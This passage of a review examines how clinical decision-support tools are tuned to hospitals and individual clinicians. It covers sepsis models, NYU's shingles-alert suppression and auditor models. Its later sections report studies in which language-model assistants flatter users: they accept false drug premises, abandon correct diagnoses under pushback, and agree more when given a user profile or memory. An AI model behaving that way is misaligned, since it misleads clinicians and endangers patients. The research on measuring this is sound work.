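Fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from the original hospital as it adapts to the new one. Yang and colleagues adjusted the weights in small steps to limit this, but warn that small steps may not be enough when two hospitals differ greatly.

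Retraining becomes harder once a model is in use. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes the problem for Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who never develops sepsis, the record alone may not show whether the treatment prevented it or the patient would not have developed it anyway.

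Another approach is to retrain only the part of a model that depends on the site. One system read three-dimensional eye scans to decide which patients needed a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans like those it had learned from, but 46% on scans from another type of scanner. The system used one model to map the tissue layers in each scan and a second to decide on referral from that map. Retraining only the first model on images from the new scanner cut the error rate there to 3%. This worked because experts can see and label the layers of an eye. In an ordinary medical record, the equivalent would be the patient's true condition, separated from the hospital's way of recording it, but nobody can label that condition directly.

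### Locally trained sepsis models

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the largest current example of site tuning, but its two recent evaluations describe the tuning differently. Wong and colleagues call it fine-tuning. Dutta and colleagues describe a process close to training from scratch, in which Epic supplied the design, the list of inputs and the training settings, and the hospital group then trained the model on its own patients' data.

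The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. Its AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between hospitals may not explain all of that range, since Kamran and colleagues also got 0.47 when they discarded every score after the first sign of treatment. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

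Local training may not explain the improvement, because Epic redesigned the model at the same time and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison. Dutta and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that local training helped. Their locally trained model reached 0.89, while Epic had reported 0.84 to 0.88 at the three health systems where it developed the model. Models usually lose accuracy at new sites, and Dutta and colleagues think local training may be why this one didn't. Scoring the same patients with a tuned and an untuned copy would be a much better test.

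Even after local training, the Mass General Brigham model was poorly calibrated, and at every threshold at least half of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill and patients are harder to rank.

At the four health systems, the model's scores were unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count was available. The share of sepsis cases that met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. More tuning wouldn't help those patients, though getting blood counts back faster might.

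### Redesigning an alert for local clinicians

A hospital can also tune an alert that uses no learned model. In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues tested two alerts at 28 primary care clinics in UCHealth, a health system in Colorado. Both alerts reminded clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that helps people with a common form of heart failure live longer. The researchers randomly assigned each clinic to Epic's commercial alert or to a custom alert they had designed with local clinicians and patients. The custom alert showed the patient's recent blood pressure and heart rate and offered an order at a suitable starting dose.

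Clinicians adopted 62% of the custom alerts and 29% of the commercial ones. Fifteen of the 106 custom alerts (14%) led to a prescription, and none of the 59 commercial alerts did.

The trial defined "adopted" generously, counting any response other than dismissing the alert outright, and the custom alert had no dismiss button. The quickest way to close it was to accept it, which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians ordered a beta-blocker by accident, although neither patient collected it. The trial was also small, because the researchers stopped it early when they saw that the commercial alert had changed no prescriptions.

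The difference in prescribing is harder to dismiss, but it may owe more to good design than to local knowledge. The commercial alert contained mistakes, such as leaving out patients allergic to beta-agonists, a different class of drug found in asthma inhalers. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that 80% of the design decisions needed no local input. Any doctor considering a beta-blocker, for example, wants to know the patient's heart rate. A vendor could make most of these improvements once for all hospitals.

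After the trial, UCHealth gave all 28 clinics the custom alert. Trinkley, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Sustained Effect of Clinical Decision Support for Heart Failure*, followed them until March 2020. In the clinics that had used the alert from the start, adoption rose from 62% to 91%, but the share of alerts that led to a prescription fell from 14% to 10%, a decline that tracking adoption alone would have missed.

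The researchers suggest that clinicians had already treated most of the suitable patients. Of the 26 patients who had triggered an alert without getting the drug and then triggered another in the later period, only one got a prescription, which fits this explanation. Many of the rest may have had good reasons to go without. When clinicians didn't prescribe, the most common reasons in the records were that a cardiologist was involved or that the patient had reacted badly to such a drug before. The study also estimates, after adjustment, that the custom alert raised prescribing by 26 percentage points over the commercial one. That is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which no group of clinics prescribed after more than 14% of alerts.

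UCHealth's staff also have to maintain the drug and allergy lists that the custom alert relies on. Even with these lists, the alert appeared during the trial for two patients with a recorded beta-blocker allergy.

### One model for every hospital, or a check at each one

Some researchers want models that work anywhere. Their best practical argument is that many hospitals have neither the data nor the staff to tune a model, but their patients still need good predictions. Testing a model at an outside hospital is also a good way to expose overfitting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes the model's performance across health systems as strong but says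 that such results remain uncommon.

Others, including Van Calster and colleagues, think that hospitals should expect models to transfer poorly and should check each one locally and repeatedly. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* reports that death rates from septic shock range from 26% in Australia to over 40% in Europe, and describes a need for tools that generalise. But the same figures can also support local checking, because a model of mortality may well need recalibrating in each place if death rates differ that much.

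The evidence is mixed on whether training on several hospitals' data is a good compromise. De Dombal found that pooled probabilities worked much better than another hospital's and nearly as well as a hospital's own. In the COVID-19 study, however, the model trained on all the trusts' data ranked patients less well at three of the four trusts than unchanged models from single trusts did.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a model can rank patients well everywhere and still need a different threshold at each hospital. Local checks are worth doing even for a model that works well across hospitals, since a hospital can't choose a threshold sensibly without them. Local retraining is harder to justify. A hospital should consider it if a check finds that the model ranks patients poorly, which neither a new threshold nor recalibration can fix, and if it has enough cases to train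 a better model. It should also ask whose habits the model has learned. This question became pressing with Watson for Oncology, a treatment recommender trained at a single New York cancer centre.

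## Fitting alerts to individual clinicians

Site tuning gives every clinician in a hospital the same alerts, but colleagues can respond to the same alert very differently. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians' response rates to a shingles vaccine reminder ranged from 0% to 92%. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe a system they built that uses these differences to decide who sees the reminder. They call it the first machine-learning model for alert suppression to be put into practice.

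### What an ignored alert means

NYU wanted to interrupt clinicians less often. Its active interruptive alerts for clinicians had grown from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. In December 2018, shingles alerts appeared 34,531 times, and clinicians ordered the vaccine after only 6.4% of them. Chen and colleagues infer that clinicians considered most of these alerts inappropriate.

Clinicians may also have overlooked the shingles reminder, which sat in a tab at the side of the screen. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* describes a similarly unobtrusive alert, which recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with diabetes. Clinicians gave no response to 94% of those alerts and told the researchers they hadn't noticed them. After the clinics made the alert interrupt clinicians as they closed a patient's chart, the share without a response fell to between 20% and 27%. Most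 of the responses were dismissals, but the researchers think clinicians came to trust the alert over time. If they are right, a system that had learned from the earlier lack of responses would have hidden the alert from people who later found it useful.

Clinicians who notice an alert can have good reasons to override it. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a review, lists reasons such as the doctor already knowing about the risk or monitoring the patient for it. The review also reports that doctors disagree about which alerts a hospital can safely remove. It cites a model that predicted overrides with 91–96% accuracy, but cautions that such a model might filter out important alerts.

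Alerts can also have a useful effect even when doctors override most of them. In *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests*, doctors in a heart surgery department saw 500 alerts that a hepatitis B test was probably an unnecessary repeat. They overrode 380 of them (76%) and ordered the test anyway. But the share of tests that were unnecessary repeats had been rising before the department introduced the alerts, and it stopped rising afterwards.

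### How the NYU system chooses which alerts to hide

Every day, the system adds the previous day's alerts to records that begin in January 2017. From these records it calculates how often each clinician has responded to the shingles alert, both over the past month and over a longer period. It combines those rates with the clinician's role, specialty and number of recent visits, and with the patient's demographics and earlier shingles alerts and orders.

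The system then retrains a set of decision trees to predict whether the clinician will respond. This is a generous acceptance label, because postponing the alert or recording that the patient refused counts as a response, just as ordering the vaccine does. A doctor who reads the reminder, decides against the vaccine and moves on without clicking counts as having ignored it.

Finally, the system scores the next day's scheduled appointments and hides the alert when the score is below a threshold. It resets the threshold daily, using records from clinicians who were not in its training data, so that about half of all alerts fall below it. The clinician's own response history affects the score most. The alert always appears for a patient's first primary care visit. During the pilot, it also appeared for all walk-in visits because the software could not yet process them.

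Chen and colleagues chose the 50% figure with clinical staff after a simulation on past alerts. The model ranked alerts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Of the 6,490 alerts in the lower-scoring half, clinicians had responded to 15, or 0.23%. The researchers estimated that hiding this half would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%.

A threshold of this kind depends on how clinicians compare with one another, so the system would still hide about half of the alerts even if every clinician at NYU became twice as likely to respond.

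### What the pilot could detect

The pilot lasted six weeks in early 2019, and the researchers turned the system on every other week.

| Weekly average | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts with a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Share of alerts with a response | 19% | 32% |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

Chen and colleagues report that the system suppressed 15,425 of 35,315 potential alerts, or 43.7%. (That total appears to cover all six weeks. Clinicians saw only about 7,700 fewer alerts in the three weeks with the system on than in the other three, so roughly half of the 15,425 may be alerts that the model marked while the system was off.)

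The share of alerts with a response rose from 19% to 32% because the hospital removed thousands of alerts that few people would have answered. The researchers offer the rise as possible evidence that clinicians respond more when there is less noise, but the number of responses fell slightly. Any hospital that judges its alerts by acceptance rate will see this improvement as soon as it starts hiding the ones people rarely answer, whether or not patients benefit.

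The fall of five vaccine orders a week was not statistically significant (P = 0.38) and could easily have arisen by chance. But with three weeks of each kind, chance could also have masked a large loss caused by the system. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 60 fewer orders a week, a fall of 18%, to about 50 more.

More weeks would narrow the interval, but slowly. If orders keep varying from week to week as they did in the pilot, a hospital would need about 17 weeks with the system on and 17 with it off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in orders. To detect a fall of five orders a week, it would need about 180 weeks of each, or seven years in total. Alternating weeks could also hide some of the harm, since a doctor who saw the reminder last week may still have the vaccine in mind this week. Randomly assigning clinicians to keep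 or lose their reminders would avoid this problem, and Chen and colleagues plan randomised trials.

### The doctor who would now respond

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how clinicians would have responded to suppressed alerts. A hospital that counts a doctor's vaccine orders still can't tell how many more she would have placed with a reminder.

Suppose a doctor ignored the shingles reminder throughout 2018 because her clinic had no vaccine in stock. The clinic starts stocking it in January, and she would now offer it to her older patients. But the system has learned that she doesn't respond, so it hides most of her reminders. She can't respond to alerts she doesn't see, so her recorded history barely changes. If the hospital logs hidden alerts as unanswered, her response rate falls further, and the model is trained on its own decisions as if they were hers. The training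 window also grows without dropping old data, so the reminders she ignored in 2018 still affect the model's predictions.

Walk-in and first visits partly solve this problem, because she still sees the reminder there and her scores will rise if she starts to respond. But these visits may be too few, or too different from her usual appointments, for the hospital to learn much from them. In 2017 and 2018, clinicians ignored 91% of alerts at walk-in visits and 87% at scheduled ones.

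The harm would also fall unevenly on patients. Because a clinician's own history counts most, the patients who lose the reminder are mainly those whose doctors ignore it, and they may already be the least likely to hear about the vaccine. Chen and colleagues report that the mix of clinicians who accepted alerts did not change during the pilot. They infer that the mix of patients offered the vaccine did not change either, but this doesn't follow, since the same doctors could have offered it to different patients. The researchers planned to check this in later work.

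### Showing a random sample of hidden alerts

A hospital can find out what it is missing by showing a small random share of the alerts it would otherwise hide. If NYU had shown 5% of the 15,425 alerts that the model marked for hiding, or about 771, clinicians would have answered about 2 of them at the simulation's response rate of 0.23%. If clinicians' habits had changed and they answered 5% of the alerts shown, they would have answered about 39.

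Each alert in the sample stands for 20 that the model marked, so the estimated loss from hiding all the marked alerts is about 40 responses if the sample gets 2, and about 780 if it gets 39. The hospital could sensibly investigate at 7 responses rather than wait for 39, because at the old rate only about one sample in 400 would get 7 or more by chance. The sample adds 771 alerts to the roughly 20,000 that the model would show anyway, an increase of about 4%.

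The sample is much less informative about individual doctors. NYU's records covered 780 clinicians, so each would see about one extra alert on average. If a doctor would now answer 5% of her hidden alerts, the hospital would have to show her 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one response. At one alert every six weeks, that would take nearly seven years. A hospital could detect responses sooner by pooling the results for each clinic or specialty. It could also restore the reminder for everyone in a clinic when something relevant changes there, such as the vaccine supply.

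Responses in the sample may also differ slightly from responses to full alerts, because a rare reminder may stand out more than one that appears at every visit.

Randomising alerts inside a record system is feasible. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes software built for such trials, which researchers at UCLA Health tested on an alert that discourages repeat tests of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The method suits only alerts that a hospital can safely hide. A patient who misses a shingles reminder can get the vaccine at her next visit, but hiding one warning about taking clarithromycin with warfarin could lead to a serious bleed, so a hospital should not hide that warning just because the doctor has often closed it.

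### When the alert is at fault

Clinicians are right to ignore some alerts, and records of their responses can help a hospital find those alerts. Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, studied 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals in the Partners Healthcare group, now Mass General Brigham. Each alert flagged a duplicate laboratory test order and advised the clinician to cancel it. The researchers trained logistic models to predict whether the clinician would comply, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.82.

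Baron and colleagues estimate that the model could have prevented more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. So up to about one hidden alert in ten would have stopped a test, whereas in the NYU simulation only about one in 430 would have received any response. Whether preventing those 1,900 alerts is worthwhile depends mainly on what a duplicate test costs the hospital and the patient. Their estimate comes from past records, so it assumes that clinicians would treat the remaining alerts as they did before.

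Clinicians complied with duplicate-test alerts less often when the patient's previous result was abnormal or when they placed the order outside a visit, for example during a phone call. Practice also seemed to differ from one clinician to another. A doctor who repeats an abnormal test may be checking whether the patient is improving. If so, the alert is wrong for any doctor doing the same, and the hospital should rewrite its rule for everyone. But if one doctor ignores duplicate alerts that her colleagues find useful, hiding them from her will mean she sees fewer alerts but still orders unnecessary tests.

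The right rule also depends on the test. In the hepatitis B study, doctors complied more often when the previous result was positive, the reverse of what Baron and colleagues found, possibly because a positive hepatitis test is often conclusive, while an abnormal potassium level needs monitoring.

Hospitals can greatly improve alerts for everyone without profiling individual clinicians. Chen and colleagues cite a hospital that used simple rules to switch off irrelevant alerts and adjust others by severity, which cut overrides from 33.6 to 4.6 per 100 orders. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes a machine-learning system at Stanford that targets repeat tests unlikely to provide useful information. A hospital that targets alerts this way has a medical reason to show or hide each one, and that reason applies to every doctor.

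### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

A hospital could also hide predictions that are probably wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested this idea on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted whether a newly arrived patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days of leaving. An auditor model, trained to detect when a prediction is likely to be wrong or uncertain, then selected which predictions to hide.

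The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records but simulated their responses to the predictions. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. They always accepted such a prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had arrived with a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time. The table shows the AUROC of each arrangement, with a range where the three auditors gave different results.

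| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

The model ranked patients better than clinicians did on arrival, and hiding its predictions lost most of the model's benefit. Clinicians did better than the model at discharge, where hiding predictions prevented most of the harm it would have done. In Boston, clinicians would still have done best with no model. A hospital should therefore compare its model with its clinicians before hiding any predictions.

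Brown and colleagues also asked whether hiding predictions would be unfair to some patients. An auditor might learn that the model does poorly for one group and hide most of its predictions there, leaving that group without the help that others receive. For each pair of groups, they calculated

gap = ½ |TPR₁ − TPR₂| + ½ |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

where TPR is a group's sensitivity and FPR is 100% minus its specificity. If the two groups have TPRs of 80% and 70%, and FPRs of 10% and 14%, the gap is 0.07. A gap of zero means that both kinds of error are equally common in the two groups.

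With the realistic models in the table, hiding some predictions often produced smaller gaps than showing them all. But where clinicians outperformed the model, their unaided decisions were either fairer than at least one form of suppression or not significantly different. The researchers added up the gaps for race, age and gender, so a smaller total could conceal a larger gap for one of them. The simulated clinicians were also designed to treat elderly patients differently, which could have directly affected the age gap.

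The fairness results don't apply to a system like NYU's, because Brown and colleagues hid predictions that seemed unreliable, not alerts that a particular doctor was likely to ignore. If hurried doctors ignore more alerts, and a hospital's poorer patients mostly see hurried doctors, a system that learns from which alerts doctors have ignored could hide more reminders about those patients without using their income. A hospital can check for this by comparing the share of alerts it hides across patient groups.

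Real clinicians may also infer something from a missing prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients in written cases who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. The clinicians first worked without AI. Then one group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

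| For the conditions where the system would hide its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice. Before they began, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the displayed diagnoses may have come to mind more easily than the ones the system withheld. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had,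 but the study was too small to test that difference formally.

NYU's system hid alerts without any message, so its effect on clinicians may have been different. But a doctor who doesn't know that her hospital hides alerts has even less reason to question why none appeared. Brown and colleagues warn that if clinicians learn that the system hides its doubtful predictions, they may trust the remaining ones too readily. If nobody updates the auditor, new kinds of error would then reach clinicians who have stopped checking for them.

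### Using past behaviour to correct a habit

A hospital can also use a record of what a doctor tends to overlook to see where she needs more help. *Social Media's Lessons for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 article, proposes sorting clinicians by how they respond to abnormal test results. A doctor who reliably orders the right treatment after reading the chart would get no interruption, while one who often fails to would get a more conspicuous alert. NYU's system would do roughly the opposite, because it hides alerts from the people who don't respond to them.

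The article warns that clinicians may resent such profiling. The profiling may also uncover differences in care that have nothing to do with patients' needs, and a hospital should decide in advance how to investigate them.

Researchers in Colorado are testing a version of this idea for heart failure. Katy Trinkley, who led the earlier beta-blocker trial at UCHealth, explains the design in *Will Clinician-Personalized Decision Support Lead to More Effective Prescribing Decisions?* (Behounek, 2023). Some clinicians wrongly believe that certain heart failure drugs are unsuitable for patients whose blood pressure is at the low end of normal. The standard alert displays an explanation to every clinician that these patients can take the drugs. The personalised alert includes the explanation only if the clinician's past prescribing shows that she generally avoids the drug in such patients.

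The Colorado and NYU systems both learn from the individual clinician and aim to reduce unnecessary information. If a doctor keeps passing over a treatment that could benefit her patients, the Colorado system gives her a reason to reconsider, while NYU's learns to stop reminding her. NYU's approach leaves her habit unchallenged, much as an assistant that agrees with its user does.

The Colorado system also has a smaller blind spot, because the hospital can see prescriptions whether or not an alert appears. If a doctor starts giving the drug to patients with low-normal blood pressure, her record will show it and the system can stop displaying the explanation to her. The hospital still can't see how a doctor who doesn't get the explanation would have responded to it.

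Inferring a misconception from prescriptions is difficult when a doctor has few relevant patients. The beta-blocker trial by Trinkley and colleagues produced only about six alerts per clinic. Suppose a doctor has seen four suitable patients with low-normal blood pressure and prescribed the drug to none. Even if she normally prescribes it to half of such patients, this would happen by chance one time in 16. She may also have had good reasons that the prescribing record doesn't contain. Misjudging her does little harm if she only reads a short explanation she didn't need, whereas a system that suppresses alerts may leave a patient untreated when it misjudges a doctor.

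The trial has no published results as of October 2026. It has 764 participants and began in February 2025, according to Tundra Space's *New Solutions to Support Evidence-based Prescribing for Heart Failure*, a copy of the trial's registry record (NCT06293794). That copy, last updated in May 2026, gives August 2027 as the completion date. An earlier copy, BiotechHunter's *Decision Support for Heart Failure Prescribing*, gave September 2025. The university's own page, CU Anschutz's *New Solutions to Support Evidence-Based Prescribing for Heart Failure*, still lists the lessons learned as "TBD".

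The randomised trial compares the personalised alert with the traditional one, so it should show whether choosing the explanation to suit the clinician leads to more prescribing. It won't show whether correcting clinicians' habits works better than adapting to them, because neither group has a system that hides alerts from clinicians who tend to ignore them. A hospital that wants to know this will have to run its own comparison, and should measure the result by how many patients are treated rather than how many alerts are accepted.

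## Language-model assistants that adapt to the clinician

An alert system that adapts to a doctor can stop giving her certain reminders. A language-model assistant can also supply reasons for what she already planned to do. If she types that she is leaning towards pneumonia, for example, the assistant may return a well-argued case for pneumonia, and she can't tell from the text whether it would have given the same answer without her remark.

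### How an assistant comes to fit its user

Language models are partly adapted to their users before a hospital buys them. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in about 64,000 pairs from three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In the collection with the weakest effect, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often largest where the user was right, so ratings explain at most part of models' tendency to agree with users.

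Developers also use language models as judges, which can make assistants more likely to agree with users who are wrong. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that avoid correcting the user, even when the user is wrong. A small model they trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

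The other ways of adapting an assistant become available once a clinician starts using it. Custom instructions are text that she writes once and the software adds to every conversation, such as "I am a lung specialist. Keep answers short." With stored memory, the software automatically saves statements from her earlier conversations as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later questions.

An assistant that drafts clinical notes can also learn from a clinician's edits. Like other acceptance labels, the edits show what she kept but not why. If she keeps deleting "consider pulmonary embolism" because she has already ruled it out in those patients, the assistant may then omit it for a patient in whom she hasn't. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study of how often this happens.

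Finally, the question itself can contain a cue, such as "I am leaning towards pneumonia". Such a cue works without stored data, so it affects even an assistant that a hospital has never tuned.

### When agreement is a fault

Much of this adaptation is harmless. A cardiologist doesn't need an explanation of what a beta-blocker is, and a surgeon may want three lines where a trainee wants a page. An assistant should also suggest drugs from the local formulary, the list of drugs that the hospital stocks. These adaptations don't change what the assistant reports about the patient's condition, whereas a sycophantic assistant makes that report less accurate by shifting it towards the user's view.

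Moving towards a doctor's view isn't always a mistake, however. She has seen the patient, and her opinion may reflect things that nobody typed. Suppose that, from the record alone, the assistant puts heart failure at 80% and pneumonia at 20%, and that nothing else is possible. Suppose also that doctors lean towards the right diagnosis in 75% of such cases, whichever of the two it is. A doctor's leaning towards pneumonia then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 75/25, or 3:

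new odds of pneumonia = (20/80) × 3 = 3/4

That is a probability of 43%. The assistant should report less certainty but still put heart failure first. It should put another diagnosis first only if such doctors are right more than 80% of the time.

Even when an assistant is right to shift its answer toward a doctor's opinion, she counts that opinion twice if she then treats the answer as a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use the term "content steering" for cases where a clinician's ideas appear in the model's later answer as if they came from independent analysis. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it wants the best single answer or an independent check, because the assistant should handle the doctor's opinion differently in each case.

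### Accepting a false premise

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models for sycophancy with medical requests that make no sense. For each of 50 drugs, they asked for text that treated the brand name and the generic name as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47, although earlier work had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. The most resistant model, Llama 3 70B, rejected 21.

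The makers of all five models have since replaced them. Newer models may correct a false premise but still bury the correction. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less and the rest answered the question anyway, so a busy doctor could easily miss the correction.

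### Changing a diagnosis after an objection

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. After each answer, another language model played a general user, not specifically a clinician, and raised four increasingly forceful objections, from mild confusion to open doubt about the AI. The table shows how often four of the models kept their first answer to the end.

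| Model | Diagnostic cases | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its diagnosis in more than half the cases after the first objection, which only expressed confusion. Every model had been instructed to be consistent in these replies, so the rates might have been worse otherwise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

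Firmness is useful only if the model keeps its right answers. On the research questions, GPT-5 dropped 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its incorrect ones, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that user pressure overrides the signals that should make a correct answer easier to defend. Models also often chose "maybe" and kept to it, which may explain part of the pattern. If most of those answers were wrong, they would raise the share of wrong answers that the models kept.

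Lopez and colleagues studied clinicians' arguments more directly. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, running each case 20 times. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model had the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
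|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o, an older model, agreed with almost anything. The reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, resisted bad arguments but also ignored most of the good ones.

A clinician can influence a model's answer before any argument begins. In a separate experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave models a case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and told them to do their own analysis. When the list left out the true diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often. The misleading input also proposed unsafe next steps. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one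 run, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11%.

A preprint on somewhat newer models, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, reports a much lower figure, with 7.1% of responses sycophantic. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, with challenges from nine kinds of user in 200 invented cases. The models may well have improved, but every case started from an undisputed correct treatment, which left less room for doubt than a difficult diagnosis would. A hospital can't estimate its own risk from either figure, because the rate depends heavily on the cases and on how hard the user pushes.

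### Profiles and stored memory

The closest evidence on custom instructions comes from outside medicine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a fictional user and designed to invite agreement. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

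In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations that 38 American students had with a chatbot over two weeks. They asked models for personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Personal advice is very different from diagnosis because it often has no correct answer.

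In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a related question in a new conversation. Of the 398 science questions, 200 were medical. Another 200 questions concerned moral dilemmas. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the misconception implied.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
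|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from one of three memory systems | 2.6–3.7% | 18.1–41.2% |

The effect on factual questions was small, which should reassure a hospital that wants an assistant to look up doses. But decisions about how cautiously to treat a frail patient depend partly on values, so the results on moral dilemmas may be a better guide to those decisions, though the study didn't test this.

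Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the step that turns a conversation into notes, when a memory system may store the user's claim but discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user also admitted the mistake. A doctor who accepts a correction but closes the window without replying may therefore leave her original error in the assistant's memory.

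When the user had been right, assistants with a memory system corrected between 38% and 43% of the science answers they had first got wrong. Assistants given the full conversation instead corrected 40%, so on these questions the memory systems added risk without much benefit. They have other uses, such as saving the doctor from repeating herself. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes a further risk, in which an assistant affirms a memory it never stored. If a doctor writes "as I told you, her kidneys are fine", the assistant may agree even though the doctor never told it this.

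### A test with three versions of each case

A hospital can measure how far an assistant follows its doctors by asking it about the same patient in three ways. The test needs about 100 past cases in which the diagnosis later became clear, for example from a culture or a biopsy. For each case, one doctor chooses a wrong diagnosis that a colleague might plausibly suspect, and a second doctor checks that the case as written doesn't make that diagnosis the best answer.

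The neutral version gives the facts and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The other two versions add the sentence "I am leaning towards…", ending with the correct diagnosis in one and the wrong diagnosis in the other. Staff put each version in a new conversation with memory switched off. They also run the neutral version twice, because a model can change its answer by chance. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its sycophancy score for this kind of instability.

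Here are invented results for an assistant that got 70 of the 100 cases right when first asked neutrally.

| Version | Correct among the 70 first answered correctly | Correct among the 30 first answered wrongly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, repeated | 67 | 3 | 70 |
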